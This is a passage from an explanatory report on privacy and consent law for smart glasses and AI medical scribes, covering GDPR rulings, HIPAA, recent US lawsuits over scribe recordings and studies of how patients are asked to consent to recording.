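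Case C-422/24 before the CJEU concerned which of two articles governed the duty to inform passengers. Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person herself, and requires it to inform her at that moment. Article 14 applies when the data come from another source. It usually gives the controller up to a month to inform people and excuses it if doing so would take disproportionate effort, so an operator with hidden cameras would prefer Article 14.

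In December 2025 the court ruled that Article 13 applied because the inspectors obtained the data directly from the passengers (Lewis Silkin, *A CJEU holiday gift*, 2025). The advocate general, who advises the court, had reasoned that observing people collects data directly from them, even if they do nothing and are unaware of it (PPC Land, *Body cameras require immediate disclosure under GDPR, EU court rules*). The company can put the most important information on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to find (CJEU, *GDPR*, 2025).

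The duty to inform is difficult to apply to glasses. Wearers cannot put a sign on every street they walk down, as a transport company can in a station. An indicator light can show that the glasses are recording, but not who will receive the images or why. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, concludes in *Smart glasses* that a light alone does not satisfy the duty. Hamburg's report suggests that wearers announce the recording aloud or wear a visible sign, but few people who buy a camera that looks like ordinary spectacles will do either.

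An AI provider might argue that it received the picture from the wearer, so Article 14 applies. The ruling doesn't settle this, because the Stockholm company's own staff operated the cameras. An argument against the provider is that its software turns a spoken question into a photograph of a stranger. If Article 14 did apply, the provider would still have to make the information publicly available.

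### Finding a legal ground

A controller that informs everyone still needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds. For bystanders, the realistic candidates are consent and legitimate interests.

The EDPB thinks a company would find it difficult to get valid consent from people with whom it has no relationship, and it rules out asking afterwards. So if a friend agrees to a pendant that is already running, her consent doesn't cover what it recorded before she agreed. If the wearer is exempt, the pendant's vendor has to deal with this problem.

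A controller can rely on legitimate interests only if its interest is genuine, the processing is necessary to achieve it, and the bystander's interests and reasonable expectations do not outweigh it. The board says this balance would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training, or for commercial uses beyond the service the wearer asked for, because bystanders would not expect them. Using a recording to answer the wearer's question is easier to defend.

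Hamburg's regulator is stricter here too, expecting the balance to favor the bystander in most everyday situations unless the wearer does something to alert her. Its main exception is for visually impaired wearers, whose interest in finding their way and taking part in social life may outweigh the bystander's. A cane or guide dog often makes these wearers recognizable, though the regulator would still judge each case separately.

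### One question on a station platform

Suppose a man waiting for a train in Hamburg asks his glasses, "What's in front of me?" The camera photographs a woman on a bench, with her face and name badge visible. The picture goes to the AI provider's servers, and a voice tells him that a woman in a blue uniform is sitting there.

| Step | The wearer | The AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| The camera photographs her | Exempt if the use is purely personal, as the EDPB reads the law; a controller, as Hamburg reads it | A controller if it decides what the camera captures and sends; it must make sure she can know |
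| Software analyzes the picture and answers | Same as above | A controller, which needs its own legal ground |
| The provider stores the picture and a contractor's staff look at it | Usually no say beyond the app's settings | A controller, responsible for the contractor it chose as its processor |
| The provider trains a model on the picture | A joint controller, in Hamburg's view | A controller, which must justify the new purpose |
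| He posts the picture publicly | A controller | Not responsible for his decision to post; the platform has duties of its own |

If the wearer asks as a security guard on duty, the exemption does not apply, and his employer will normally be the controller. If the software matches the woman's face to a name, the GDPR's stronger protection for biometric data applies, and both he and the provider need one of the few exceptions to it.

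A bystander can ask the wearer to delete the picture, but that may not be enough. Hamburg's investigators found that deleting the chat history in Meta's app leaves the same queries in a separate voice log, which the wearer must also clear. The wearer cannot delete any copy in a training set.

Hamburg's regulator puts the most responsibility on the wearer when Meta trains AI on his interactions, which it does for European users unless they opt out. The regulator argues that the wearer's use is then no longer private, because the data go to a company for its own purpose, and that he and Meta become joint controllers. Both then need a legal ground for using the woman's picture, and in the regulator's view neither has one.

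The argument closes a loophole, but a wearer who leaves a default setting alone probably isn't deciding anything about training. Solove's evidence on opt-outs suggests that most people never look at such settings. The CJEU's *Fashion ID* ruling, which the regulator cites, concerned an online clothing shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its site. The court held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did afterwards. By analogy, the man on the platform might share responsibility for sending the picture but not for the training, and the woman would have a claim against Meta in either case.

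Meta's best precedent is a May 2025 ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, which accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for training AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Hamburg's regulator answers that those users had accounts, had chosen to publish, and could object after an information campaign. The woman on the bench has no account and doesn't know about the picture. The distinction seems sound because the balancing test depends on what people can reasonably expect.

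EU rules on AI training may change. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that member states agreed a position in October 2026 on amending the GDPR to explicitly recognize legitimate interests as a ground for AI training. The European Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to such training, but the member states' version keeps the existing right, under which a company can sometimes continue despite an objection. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that the change would let companies "continue training without obstacles". The change would affect bystanders less than it seems, because people can't object to a recording they never noticed. The activist Theresia Crone told Soares that it is already very hard to prove that a company trained on someone's data.

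Courts may act before lawmakers do. On November 26, 2026, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses and to bar Meta from training on recordings of people in the Netherlands, with a ruling due by December 24. Two days earlier, Germany's federation of consumer organizations sued Ray-Ban, alleging that it had not told buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law. If Hamburg's regulator is right about wearers, that omission left buyers unaware of their own legal duties.

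### New Zealand and the G7

New Zealand's law is more lenient towards wearers. Privacy Commissioner Michael Webster said in August 2026 that personal use of smart glasses will generally not breach the Privacy Act, which has an exception for personal or domestic purposes. People filmed without their consent can ask the wearer to stop, but the filming is probably legal. Webster considers it good practice to ask people before filming them, and says wearers should not rely on others noticing the recording light.

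The exception ends if someone collects, uses or shares the information in a "highly offensive" way. Relevant factors include how the wearer filmed, how sensitive the information is and how vulnerable the person recorded is. Disabling the warning light could count against the wearer. Webster suggests asking whether an onlooker would find the recording creepy.

New Zealand's test and the EDPB's exempt different recordings. A man who secretly films a distressed stranger and keeps the clip to himself might stay within the household exemption on the board's reading but could lose New Zealand's exception. If he posts a harmless street scene on a public account, he loses the European exemption immediately but may keep New Zealand's exception. The European test is easier to apply because anyone can see whether an account is public, whereas people will disagree about what is creepy.

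An organization whose employees use smart glasses for work must comply with New Zealand's Privacy Act in full. Webster offers less recourse against manufacturers. He agrees that the legal framework should be reviewed, and reports that commentators are asking whether the personal exception is too generous and whether the rules make vendors design for privacy.

*Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium that France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, compiled in June, sets out the existing positions of the G7 privacy regulators and creates no new duties. European and British regulators already agreed that posting a recording publicly usually makes the wearer a controller. The compendium also notes that getting consent from people in the background can be practically impossible. The CNIL itself advises wearers to tell those nearby when the glasses are active, to switch off recording when they no longer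 need it, and to get explicit consent before publishing anyone's image.

Some of the rules in the compendium protect the wearer rather than the bystander. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, for example, a company needs the wearer's consent before it stores or reads information on smart glasses, which count as a user's device.

Japan's regulator has addressed a situation closer to the bystander's. Some advertising screens there photograph whoever is in front of them, estimate the person's age or sex, and pick an advertisement to match. Even if the operator deletes the photograph immediately, the regulator requires it to specify this purpose and either notify people of it or publish it. Glasses that guess a stranger's mood and discard the image raise the same issue, though the Japanese rule requires only notice.

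### Bartone v. Meta

Two customers, Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of California, brought the best-known US lawsuit over who saw smart-glasses footage. They sued Meta and the eyewear company Luxottica of America in a California federal court on March 4, 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026) explains that they had relied on slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". They allege that Meta didn't make clear that workers at Sama, a contractor in Kenya, were reviewing video from the glasses to help train its AI.

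Meta replied that media stay on the device unless the wearer chooses to share them. Sama told Meta that it knew of no workflow in which staff reviewed sexual content or saw consistently unblurred faces.

The complaint describes a man who put his glasses on a bedside table and left the room. His partner came in and changed her clothes, not knowing that the glasses were still recording, and the footage went to Kenya for labeling. She has the most to complain about, but the suit was written for buyers. Its claims include false advertising, consumer fraud, breach of contract and breach of warranty, and its proposed class is everyone in the United States who bought the glasses. She had bought nothing and had seen no promise from Meta. Lawyers for the buyers did not add people recorded by the glasses until the end of August.

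Under the GDPR, her partner, who recorded her by accident at home, would probably be exempt, but Meta would be the controller for sending the footage to Sama and having people label it. She could complain to a regulator and seek compensation from Meta without being a customer, provided she learned that the footage existed. Members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission about European users' footage that went to the same contractor, according to Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches*.

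## Medical permission to record: HIPAA and its limits

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but it has a detailed health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which governs how health providers, insurers and their contractors use patient information. A clinic that calls its scribe "HIPAA-compliant" is making a claim about who may handle the recording. Whether the clinician had permission to record depends mostly on state law.

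### Why HIPAA doesn't require consent

The HIPAA privacy rule protects information that identifies a person, concerns their health or care, and is held by a provider, an insurer or one of their contractors. This includes a scribe's audio, transcript and draft note. A provider normally needs the patient's written authorization to use or share this information, but section 164.506 makes an exception for treatment, payment and health care operations, meaning the routine business of running a clinic. A hospital can send a scan to a surgeon, a bill to an insurer or a batch of charts to its quality reviewers without asking the patient.

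The first version of the rule, from 2000, required doctors to get consent for these purposes. Pharmacists objected that they couldn't fill a phoned-in prescription until the patient arrived and signed. In 2002, before most providers had to comply, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made consent optional.

Sharing a recording with a scribe vendor takes one more step, because the vendor doesn't treat patients. Under HIPAA, a contractor that handles patient information for a provider is a business associate, and the provider must sign a contract limiting what the contractor may do. The HIPAA Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Platform Illegally Recorded Patient-Clinician Conversations* applies both rules to Abridge, whose scribe is at the center of the current lawsuits. Abridge processes recordings at its clients' direction and for their operations, so HIPAA requires no patient consent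 as long as each client has a compliant contract.

Under HIPAA, a patient can still ask her provider not to use her information in a particular way for treatment, payment or operations, but the provider may almost always refuse. HIPAA alone would not have required XY's hospital to offer a form for declining the scribe.

### What HIPAA restricts

A business associate may use patient information only as its contract allows, and the contract can't authorize most uses that would be illegal for the hospital. The vendor must protect the information, report breaches, and, if feasible, return or destroy what it holds when the contract ends. It generally can't sell the information or use it for marketing without the patient's signed authorization.

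The rule also requires providers to share no more than the minimum necessary for operations. A patient could argue that recording the whole visit exceeds that minimum. The clinic would probably answer that the software needs the full audio to pick out the relevant parts.

A vendor's reuse of recordings is harder to classify. The rule lets a business associate use information for its own management and administration if the contract permits, but it doesn't mention training AI models. Using a hospital's recordings to improve speech recognition for that hospital's notes is arguably work for the hospital, but using them to build a product for other customers is work for the vendor itself.

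HIPAA doesn't restrict de-identified information, so vendors can avoid the question by removing whatever identifies people, if their contract allows it. They can have an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Or they can delete 18 kinds of identifiers of the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members, provided the company doesn't actually know that what remains could identify the patient. The 18 include names, dates more specific than a year, full-face photographs, and biometric identifiers such as "voice prints".

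If a patient said, "My brother stopped taking his lithium in March," a vendor using the deletion method would remove "in March" from the transcript, along with the brother's name if it appeared. The vendor could then keep the rest of the sentence and train on it without asking the patient or the brother, provided nothing else in the transcript pointed to the family.

The rule doesn't settle whether a recording of ordinary speech counts as a voice print, which is a set of measurements that identifies a speaker. The cautious reading is that it does, because anyone with suitable software could make a voice print from the recording. Ontario's privacy regulator has warned that it may be "virtually impossible to de-identify" voice recordings, as Atiku (2026) reports in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on scribes. Transcripts are therefore much safer than audio for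 a vendor that wants to reuse de-identified data.

HIPAA gives extra protection to a therapist's private notes on a counseling session, but only if the therapist keeps them apart from the rest of the record. An AI scribe's note doesn't qualify because it is written for the chart. This already affects many patients. The rollout of the Abridge scribe that Kaiser Permanente announced in 2024 included mental health clinicians, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026).

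HIPAA also applies only to the health system and its contractors, so a patient who films the waiting room with her own glasses has no duties under it.

### The scribe lawsuits

HIPAA sets a minimum and leaves stricter state privacy laws in force. California's Section 632 requires doctors to get the patient's consent before recording a visit, while doctors in Kansas need only their own consent, but HIPAA treats both recordings the same way. The law firm Alston & Bird therefore warns health systems that HIPAA is "not a complete shield" against the suits patients have begun to file.

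Jose Saucedo learned from his own chart that his medical appointment had been recorded, de Marco (2025) reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. The appointment was at a Sharp clinic in San Diego in July 2025, three months after the health system began using Abridge. Saucedo alleges that nobody told him about the recording or gave him a chance to refuse it, yet his chart notes stated that he had received an explanation and consented. When he complained, the clinic allegedly apologized, confirmed the recording, and told him that the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

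Saucedo sued on November 26, 2025, under section 632 and California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which generally requires written authorization before a provider shares identifiable medical information. His lawyers argue that sending audio outside the organization is enough for liability, even if nobody at the vendor listens, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025). He estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At $5,000 per patient, damages under the recording law alone would be $500 million. He also wants Sharp to correct the charts.

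The most serious allegation concerns the chart entries. A clinic that asks for consent aloud usually has only the chart to prove it. Saucedo's complaint alleges that the software inserted the consent statement automatically. If so, the statement would have appeared whether or not the clinician had asked, and would therefore be worthless as evidence even for visits where the patient did agree. Fisher Phillips advises businesses to switch off any such default and have a person confirm each consent.

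*Washington v. Sutter Health*, filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California on April 8, 2026, concerns the same scribe. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) brings claims for two Sutter patients and one patient of MemorialCare, another California health system. Besides the two laws in Saucedo's case, it relies on the federal Wiretap Act, California's unfair competition law and the civil wrong of intrusion upon seclusion. It alleges that the health systems gave clinicians no standard script for asking permission to record and gave patients no reliable signal that a recording was under way. It is less detailed than Saucedo's complaint, with no description of what any of the three patients heard at a particular appointment and no false chart entries in its account of the facts.

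The federal Act's one-party exception probably covers the doctor, so the patients would have to show a criminal or tortious purpose. The medical confidentiality claim also faces an obstacle, because California's act lets providers share information with companies that process medical data or do administrative work for them. That exception fits a vendor that only drafts notes, but it fits less well if the vendor also uses the recordings to improve its models, which the complaint alleges only "upon information and belief". The section 632 claim looks stronger because it doesn't depend on what the vendor did afterwards. A violation would be complete once the doctor recorded the visit without consent.

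Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling on consent. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reports that the Sharp case was still open when the Sutter case followed, and that Abridge's website offers clinicians a script for asking for consent. That script will make it hard for a health system using Abridge to argue that asking was impractical.

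Newer suits make different arguments depending on state law. A class action in Pennsylvania, an all-party consent state, challenges the recording itself, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*. In Ohio, a one-party consent state, a parent's suit against Dayton Children's Hospital focuses on how the conversations were used afterward. Her two children had received care there, including mental health care. According to Van Alstin (2026) in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, the parent says that nobody mentioned the scribe and that Abridge used the conversations, which the complaint calls "raw materials", to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. If they are true, a parent who had agreed to a recording for the doctor's note could still object to the training.

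A Washington State judge has ruled that a patient had no right to a scribe's recording of her own visit. Gail Renee Raphael had sought the audio of a telehealth appointment with her primary care doctor (Law360, *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*). The judge held that the audio served an administrative purpose and was akin to handwritten notes (AMA, *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*). The comparison is weak in one respect, since the audio contains the patient's own voice and not just the doctor's account of the visit. If other courts follow the ruling, a patient in Saucedo's position could find it hard to show that the chart was wrong. The opening seconds of the audio might reveal whether the clinician had asked for consent, but the vendor would delete them within weeks.

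### Companions, roommates and absent relatives

HIPAA gives rights to the person the health information is about. In practice, hospitals organize those rights around charts, so patients can read their own chart, ask for corrections and complain about misuse. Scribes complicate this because they also record people who have no chart, or whose chart is separate from the patient's.

| Person | What the scribe picks up | Whose information it is under HIPAA | Consent under California's recording law |
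|---|---|---|---|
| A daughter who comes with her mother | Her account of her mother's falls, and a mention of her own miscarriage | The mother's; the daughter has an arguable claim to the part about herself | Required if she takes part in the conversation |
| The roommate behind the curtain | Her talk with a nurse about a biopsy | The roommate's, since she is a patient too | Probably required, if the law protects the talk at all |
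| The brother who stopped taking lithium | His diagnosis and medication | The patient's | Not required |

The daughter has the clearest claim to be asked for consent, because she is a party to the conversation as soon as she speaks. Alston & Bird tells health systems to check whether spouses and caretakers in the room know about the recording and its purpose. Her position is weaker after the recording. HIPAA's definition of protected health information refers to "an individual", not a patient, so she could argue that the miscarriage is her protected information. But the remark is in her mother's chart, which her mother can read and she normally can't.

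The roommate is in nearly the opposite position, because the hospital already owes her confidentiality and the vendor would have to protect her words like any other patient's. But HIPAA permits incidental disclosures, such as a visitor overhearing a doctor, if the hospital took reasonable precautions and the underlying activity was lawful. A hospital could argue that a phone picking up a voice through a curtain is also incidental. That argument would not cover a draft note that put her biopsy in her neighbor's chart, where the neighbor could read it. Under recording law, the roommate is in much the same position as strangers overheard on a bus. The doctor at the next bed would probably argue that he meant to record only his own patient, or that nobody expects much privacy behind a curtain.

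The brother has the least protection, although the information is entirely about him. HIPAA counts illnesses in family members as part of a person's genetic information, so his bipolar disorder is legally part of his sister's health information. She can ask the clinic to correct an error, but he can't, even if she has confused him with a cousin. The de-identification list gives him some protection because it requires removing relatives' identifiers, but only if the vendor chooses that method.

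HHS has come closest to addressing bystanders in its guidance on film crews. In 2011, a crew from the ABC program *NY Med* filmed a dying man in a New York hospital. ABC blurred his face, but his widow recognized him while watching the episode. In 2016, the hospital paid $2.2 million to settle with HHS over the filming of a dying patient and another in distress.

Under the guidance, a hospital may not let a media crew into a treatment area without first getting written authorization from everyone whose health information the crew could see or hear. Blurring faces or altering voices afterwards doesn't make up for a missing authorization, because the violation occurs when the crew gains access. The guidance doesn't require hospitals to keep crews out of places that are open to the public, such as some waiting rooms.

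The guidance is more lenient when a hospital hires a crew to make something such as a training video. That crew can become a business associate, and the hospital needs patients' authorization only before it publishes the material. A scribe vendor with a contract looks like the hired crew, which explains why the roommate cannot veto the recording under HIPAA. A vendor that kept recordings to develop its own products would look more like the television crew. The analogy is imperfect because ABC showed the man's death to the public, while training a model may expose a recording to only a few engineers. But under the guidance, access itself is the harm, so a small audience would not excuse the hospital.

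### What health systems and regulators ask for

California has some of the most demanding US guidance for AI scribes. The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) tells clinicians to get explicit consent from everyone in the room before recording each visit. Under the guide, clinicians can accept spoken consent if they document it, but they can't substitute a sign on the wall or compliance with HIPAA. If anyone withdraws consent, the clinician should stop recording immediately. The center is a federally funded advisory body, not a regulator, so its guide interprets the law without adding to it.

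The guide's model script tells patients that a "secure AI tool" will record the conversation to draft a note, that the clinician will review the note, and that refusing won't affect their care. It doesn't mention that a vendor will receive the audio, how long the vendor will keep it or whether it may train on it. A patient who agrees has consented to the recording, but by Faden and Beauchamp's definition she has hardly authorized what the vendor does with it.

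UC Davis, a university health system in Sacramento, applies a similar rule and adds restrictions by subject. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* (Wright, Seaters and DeLemos, 2026) reports that its clinicians may not use the scribe for visits about abortion, contraception, fertility or gender-affirming care, and must stop recording if one of these subjects comes up. The clinician usually can't stop the recording before a patient raises such a subject, so the scribe may still capture her first sentence about it. The system deletes the audio after 30 days.

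The paper describes how UC Davis introduced the scribe to nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Their unions worried about surveillance and discipline, and state law required the health system to negotiate with them. The clinicians got a trial period, training, a guarantee that using the scribe was optional, and a promise that the health system would not use the recordings to monitor them, except in cases of suspected misconduct. Patients had no one comparable to negotiate for them. During the trial, clinicians used the scribe in 5,403 of 8,100 visits, but nobody collected the reasons for leaving it off in the others, so the health system can't tell how many patients refused.

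The University of Kansas Medical Center requires patients to consent in writing to all technology used in their visits, although neither Kansas nor Missouri, where it provides most of its care, requires consent to an audio recording. Albrecht, Shanks and colleagues (2025) mention the policy in *Enhancing clinical documentation with ambient artificial intelligence*, a survey of clinicians that has an Abridge employee among its authors. Of 181 clinicians offered the scribe, 133 recorded at least five visits, so the paperwork didn't prevent wide use. A signature is better evidence of consent than an automatic chart entry, but a form that covers every technology may not make a patient think about the scribe.

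Other countries differ on whether patients need to be asked at all. Atiku analyzed 74 English-language documents from regulators, governments and health systems, collected through May 2026. Only 13 deal directly with scribes, and the rest cover related matters such as medical devices and privacy. He found that regulators specify transparency requirements more consistently than consent requirements.

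NHS England asks health organizations to be "transparent about how information is used and shared", and an Australian safety body accepts waiting-room posters as a way to tell patients about an AI scribe. Saskatchewan's privacy commissioner, by contrast, expects health organizations to have a procedure for getting and documenting "express written consent" before they use a scribe. Alberta's medical regulator advises against relying on implied consent, and New Zealand's requires informed consent to record a consultation with AI.

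Atiku's most useful observation concerns the burden of refusing. Ontario requires clinics to give patients who decline the "same or similar level of care", and Saskatchewan asks whether staff will be available to take notes by hand. Few of the documents specify who does the extra typing or whether the appointment gets longer. If a doctor who is already running late has to do the typing, she has a reason to press the patient to agree, much as XY's doctor did.

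He also describes a "drafting fiction", the convention that AI-written text is only a draft until a clinician approves it. Patient leaflets present this review as a safeguard, but few documents specify how much time a clinician should have for it. That may help explain how a false statement of consent could enter a chart such as Saucedo's. A clinician checking a note for clinical errors could easily miss a standard sentence at the end, and signing the note would make it an official record.

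Atiku coded the study's documents alone and discarded 344 of 714 coding decisions when he checked his first pass. He published a supporting passage for each one he kept. He left out advice from professional associations such as the British Medical Association because they have no regulatory power. His 17 codes include equity, staff training and data deletion, but none covers companions or other third parties, so the analysis can't show how often regulators mention them.

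## What patients agree to, and how they are asked

In clinics that ask patients before using a scribe, the clinician usually asks aloud when the visit begins. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, found this by reviewing what health care organizations had published about their procedures. By Faden and Beauchamp's definition, a patient's agreement is consent only if she understands what she is allowing and isn't giving in to pressure. In studies of video cameras and, more recently, scribes, the share of patients who agreed has ranged from 6% to 100%, and much of the difference seems to come from how the clinic asked.

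### A short description and a longer one

Lawrence and colleagues studied a scribe pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians, and surveyed 103 patients through Dscout, a commercial research app that paid each patient $30 for an hour. When given basic information about the technology, 84 patients (81.6%) consented. Only 57 (55.3%) consented when the description also covered the AI features, data storage and a company's involvement.

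The paper uses the word "consented", but these patients were almost certainly saying what they would choose. They were responding in an app to sample wording, after the visits at which they had met a scribe. Clinicians in the study did ask for permission at each visit, but the paper doesn't report how many patients refused. Refusing is easier in an app, with no doctor to disappoint, so more patients would probably accept the longer description in an exam room than did on their phones. The lower figure is still useful because it is closer to what patients want when nobody is waiting for their answer.

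The same people apparently read both descriptions, and the second may have made them wary simply because it added detail. It added several facts at once, so nobody can tell which one put people off. One clue is that 61 patients (59.2%) did not want the vendor to have their data, although a scribe normally sends the recording to its vendor. Since 84 of the 103 had agreed to the short description, at least 42 must have agreed to it while objecting to a basic part of how the product works. Some of them may have taken "shared" to mean sold or passed on, which would make the conflict between their answers smaller.

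Nearly all the patients said that knowing how the clinic used the audio, where it went and who had access would be important to their decision. A short description leaves these things out, and so does the model script from the California Telehealth Resource Center. Clinicians often can't supply this information, because many in the study didn't know how the vendor stored the data. The product team told one internist that it would keep data for up to a year and study transcripts to improve the technology, and the internist wasn't comfortable with that.

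The sample was small, and four in five participants had a college degree. All were English speakers who answer surveys for money. The researchers recruited only patients who said they had already had a visit with a scribe, which would leave out anyone who always refuses.

Other surveys have mostly tested reactions to a short description. For *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (2025), Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues emailed 9,171 patients before UC Davis introduced its scribe. The email described a phone-like tool that listens to the visit and writes notes. It said that physicians would review the notes and that patients would know about the device, but didn't mention a vendor. Of the 1,893 patients who completed the survey, 48% expected the scribe to improve their visits, 33% were neutral and 19% expected it to make them worse. Their average view may be more favorable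 than that of all patients, because 87% were over 50, compared with about 45% of the clinic's patients, and the few young adults who replied were more skeptical.

British results are similar. In a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, 48% were comfortable with a scribe for routine health matters, according to Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026). *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) surveyed 55 people in a fracture clinic waiting room in Watford, near London. About 48% said they would be likely to opt in, and 24% said they would be unlikely to.

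Doctors who use scribes report fewer refusals than that. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed British general practitioners (GPs), 141 of whom used a scribe. Of the 89 who routinely asked for consent, 79 said that no more than a tenth of their patients declined. These are the doctors' own estimates, and early adopters may be unusually good at explaining the technology. But people may also find it easier to object on a questionnaire than in front of the doctor who wants to use the scribe.

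### Filmed consultations in Britain

British family doctors faced the same question in the early 1980s, when they were filming consultations to teach trainees and review their own work. *The reactions of patients to a video camera in the consulting room* (Martin and Martin, 1984) covered 637 visits to five doctors at a practice in Bedford. Another partner felt uncomfortable on camera and didn't take part.

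In some sessions, a receptionist gave patients a form that explained the filming and asked them to tick a box. In others, patients learned about the camera only when they walked into the room, where the doctor explained its purpose and asked whether they minded. Of the 394 patients given the form, 78 (20%) refused, compared with 8 of the 243 (3%) asked by the doctor.

Only two of the doctors used both methods, so their figures give a fairer comparison. Doctor C's patients refused 12% of the time on the form and 2% in person. For Doctor E the rates were 21% and 6%, and for the two doctors combined they were 15% and 3%. Both doctors used the form first and asked in person later, without randomizing patients, so something else may have changed between the two periods. For example, the doctors may have become more relaxed about the camera.

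Patients were more likely to agree when asked in person, but those who did seem to have understood the filming slightly less well. In questionnaires filled in afterwards, 93% of those who had agreed by signing a form said they understood why the doctor was filming, compared with 84% of those who had agreed in person. This suggests that the higher rate of agreement was not due to doctors explaining the filming better than the form did.

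A semi-rural practice in Scotland then tried to remove the pressure to agree. It left explanatory letters in the waiting area, and of 273 patients who came back to reception, 61 (22%) agreed to be filmed at a later date. It then gave 830 patients a letter asking whether they wished to be filmed, and 48 (6%) volunteered. The doctors concluded that patients do mind being filmed and that the usual ways of asking were coercive.

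A reader of the journal that published the results objected that the practice had measured how many patients would volunteer, not how many would consent. Volunteering took a good deal of effort, the reader argued, and many people who wouldn't bother would still say yes if asked. Two psychiatric researchers added that some patients might not have read or understood the letter. When they had given patients written information and stayed to answer questions, about 80% of more than 800 people had agreed. They thought a pressured procedure can count people as willing who would otherwise refuse, but a passive one can miss people who would have agreed if somebody had explained.

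Later evidence supports the objection. In *Consent rates for video-recording general practice consultations*, Neal, Ali and colleagues (2004) asked 260 consecutive patients, with help from professional interpreters, and 77.3% agreed. Rates were similar for White and South Asian patients, and for people who understood English well and those who didn't. Still, the Scottish result shows that 6% and 97% can both be accurate answers to different questions about the same practice. Themessl-Huber, Humphris and colleagues (2008) reviewed the research in *Audio-visual recording of patient–GP consultations for research purposes* and found that refusal rates ranged from 0 to 83% in video studies and from 3 to 83% in audio studies. The studies often gave too little detail about recruitment to explain the spread.

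### What moves the rate

The default matters a great deal. Patients in Scotland who ignored the letter were counted as refusing, while patients who ignore a sign about a scribe are usually counted as agreeing. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 2.5 million uses of a scribe at Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused after a standard notice, such as a sign or a spoken explanation. That rate doesn't distinguish patients who didn't mind from those who never read the sign.

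Of the British GPs in Blease and colleagues' survey, 141 used scribes, and 52 of those didn't routinely seek patients' consent. One GP relied on notices around the practice and on the consulting room doors and desks. Another saw no difference between a scribe and the dictaphone that GPs have long used for referral letters without asking anyone, although a dictaphone doesn't record the patient.

Like the default, the effort of opting out favours use of the scribe. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes a patient who felt "violated" on discovering that a GP had used one. The practice's website explained how to opt out, but nobody mentioned the scribe at the appointment, so the patient would have had to look for a notice about something they didn't know existed. Had they known, they would have held back some of what they told the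 GP.

Who asks for consent also matters. Block, Schaffner and Coulehan (1985), in *Ethical Problems of Recording Physician-Patient Interactions in Family Practice Settings*, argued that a request from one's own physician is partly coercive, because the physician is in effect asking for a favor. They thought that patients who badly want to please their doctor, or who can't pay for their care, were most at risk. An internist at NYU asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Other doctors there described patients who were happy to agree to anything that made the doctor's life easier.

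Refusing a scribe also leaves the doctor with extra typing, which refusing a video camera did not. But Block and colleagues thought consent was easier to justify when a recording helped the patient as well as other people, and a scribe may give her a more attentive doctor and a better note. The doctor's influence also has limits. In Watford, 35% of patients said a clinician's recommendation would make them more likely to consent, 53% that it would make no difference and 11% that it would make them less likely.

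One NYU patient suggested that the front desk ask for consent, so that nobody felt pressured by the doctor. Some clinicians agreed, partly because it would save them time. Another clinician thought it was more honest to ask when pressing the record button, because anything else "feels sneaky somehow". A receptionist may also know even less than the doctor about where the audio goes.

Patients also want time to decide. In Bedford, 39% of the people who refused filming said they hadn't had enough notice to decide, compared with 17% of those who agreed. Among the UC Davis respondents, 43% wanted to hear about the scribe when they made the appointment, and 32% on reaching the exam room. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a focus group study, one participant wanted to learn about a scribe, think it over and "then decide". The RCGP, the professional body for British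 GPs, had similarly said in its guidelines on filming that patients should have time to reflect and that the wording of a consent form should not assume they will normally agree.

Busy clinics have little time to explain AI scribes to patients. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area. One, at a rural walk-in clinic, needed two to five minutes of a 10-to-15-minute visit to explain the scribe to a new patient. Asking can also make patients suspicious. A doctor at NYU reported that some wonder why anyone has to ask.

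Lawrence and colleagues recommend that the clinic send information before the visit and that the clinician confirm the patient's decision just before recording. Patients would opt in, and could perhaps agree to a scribe for routine visits but not for mental health assessments. Sending information early gives patients time to decide and lets them decline without facing the doctor, while confirming at the visit reaches those who never opened the message. Neither step will help much if the message is as vague as the short description in the survey, and Solove's evidence on "I agree" boxes suggests that patients can still agree on a portal without reading anything.

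### Sensitive subjects

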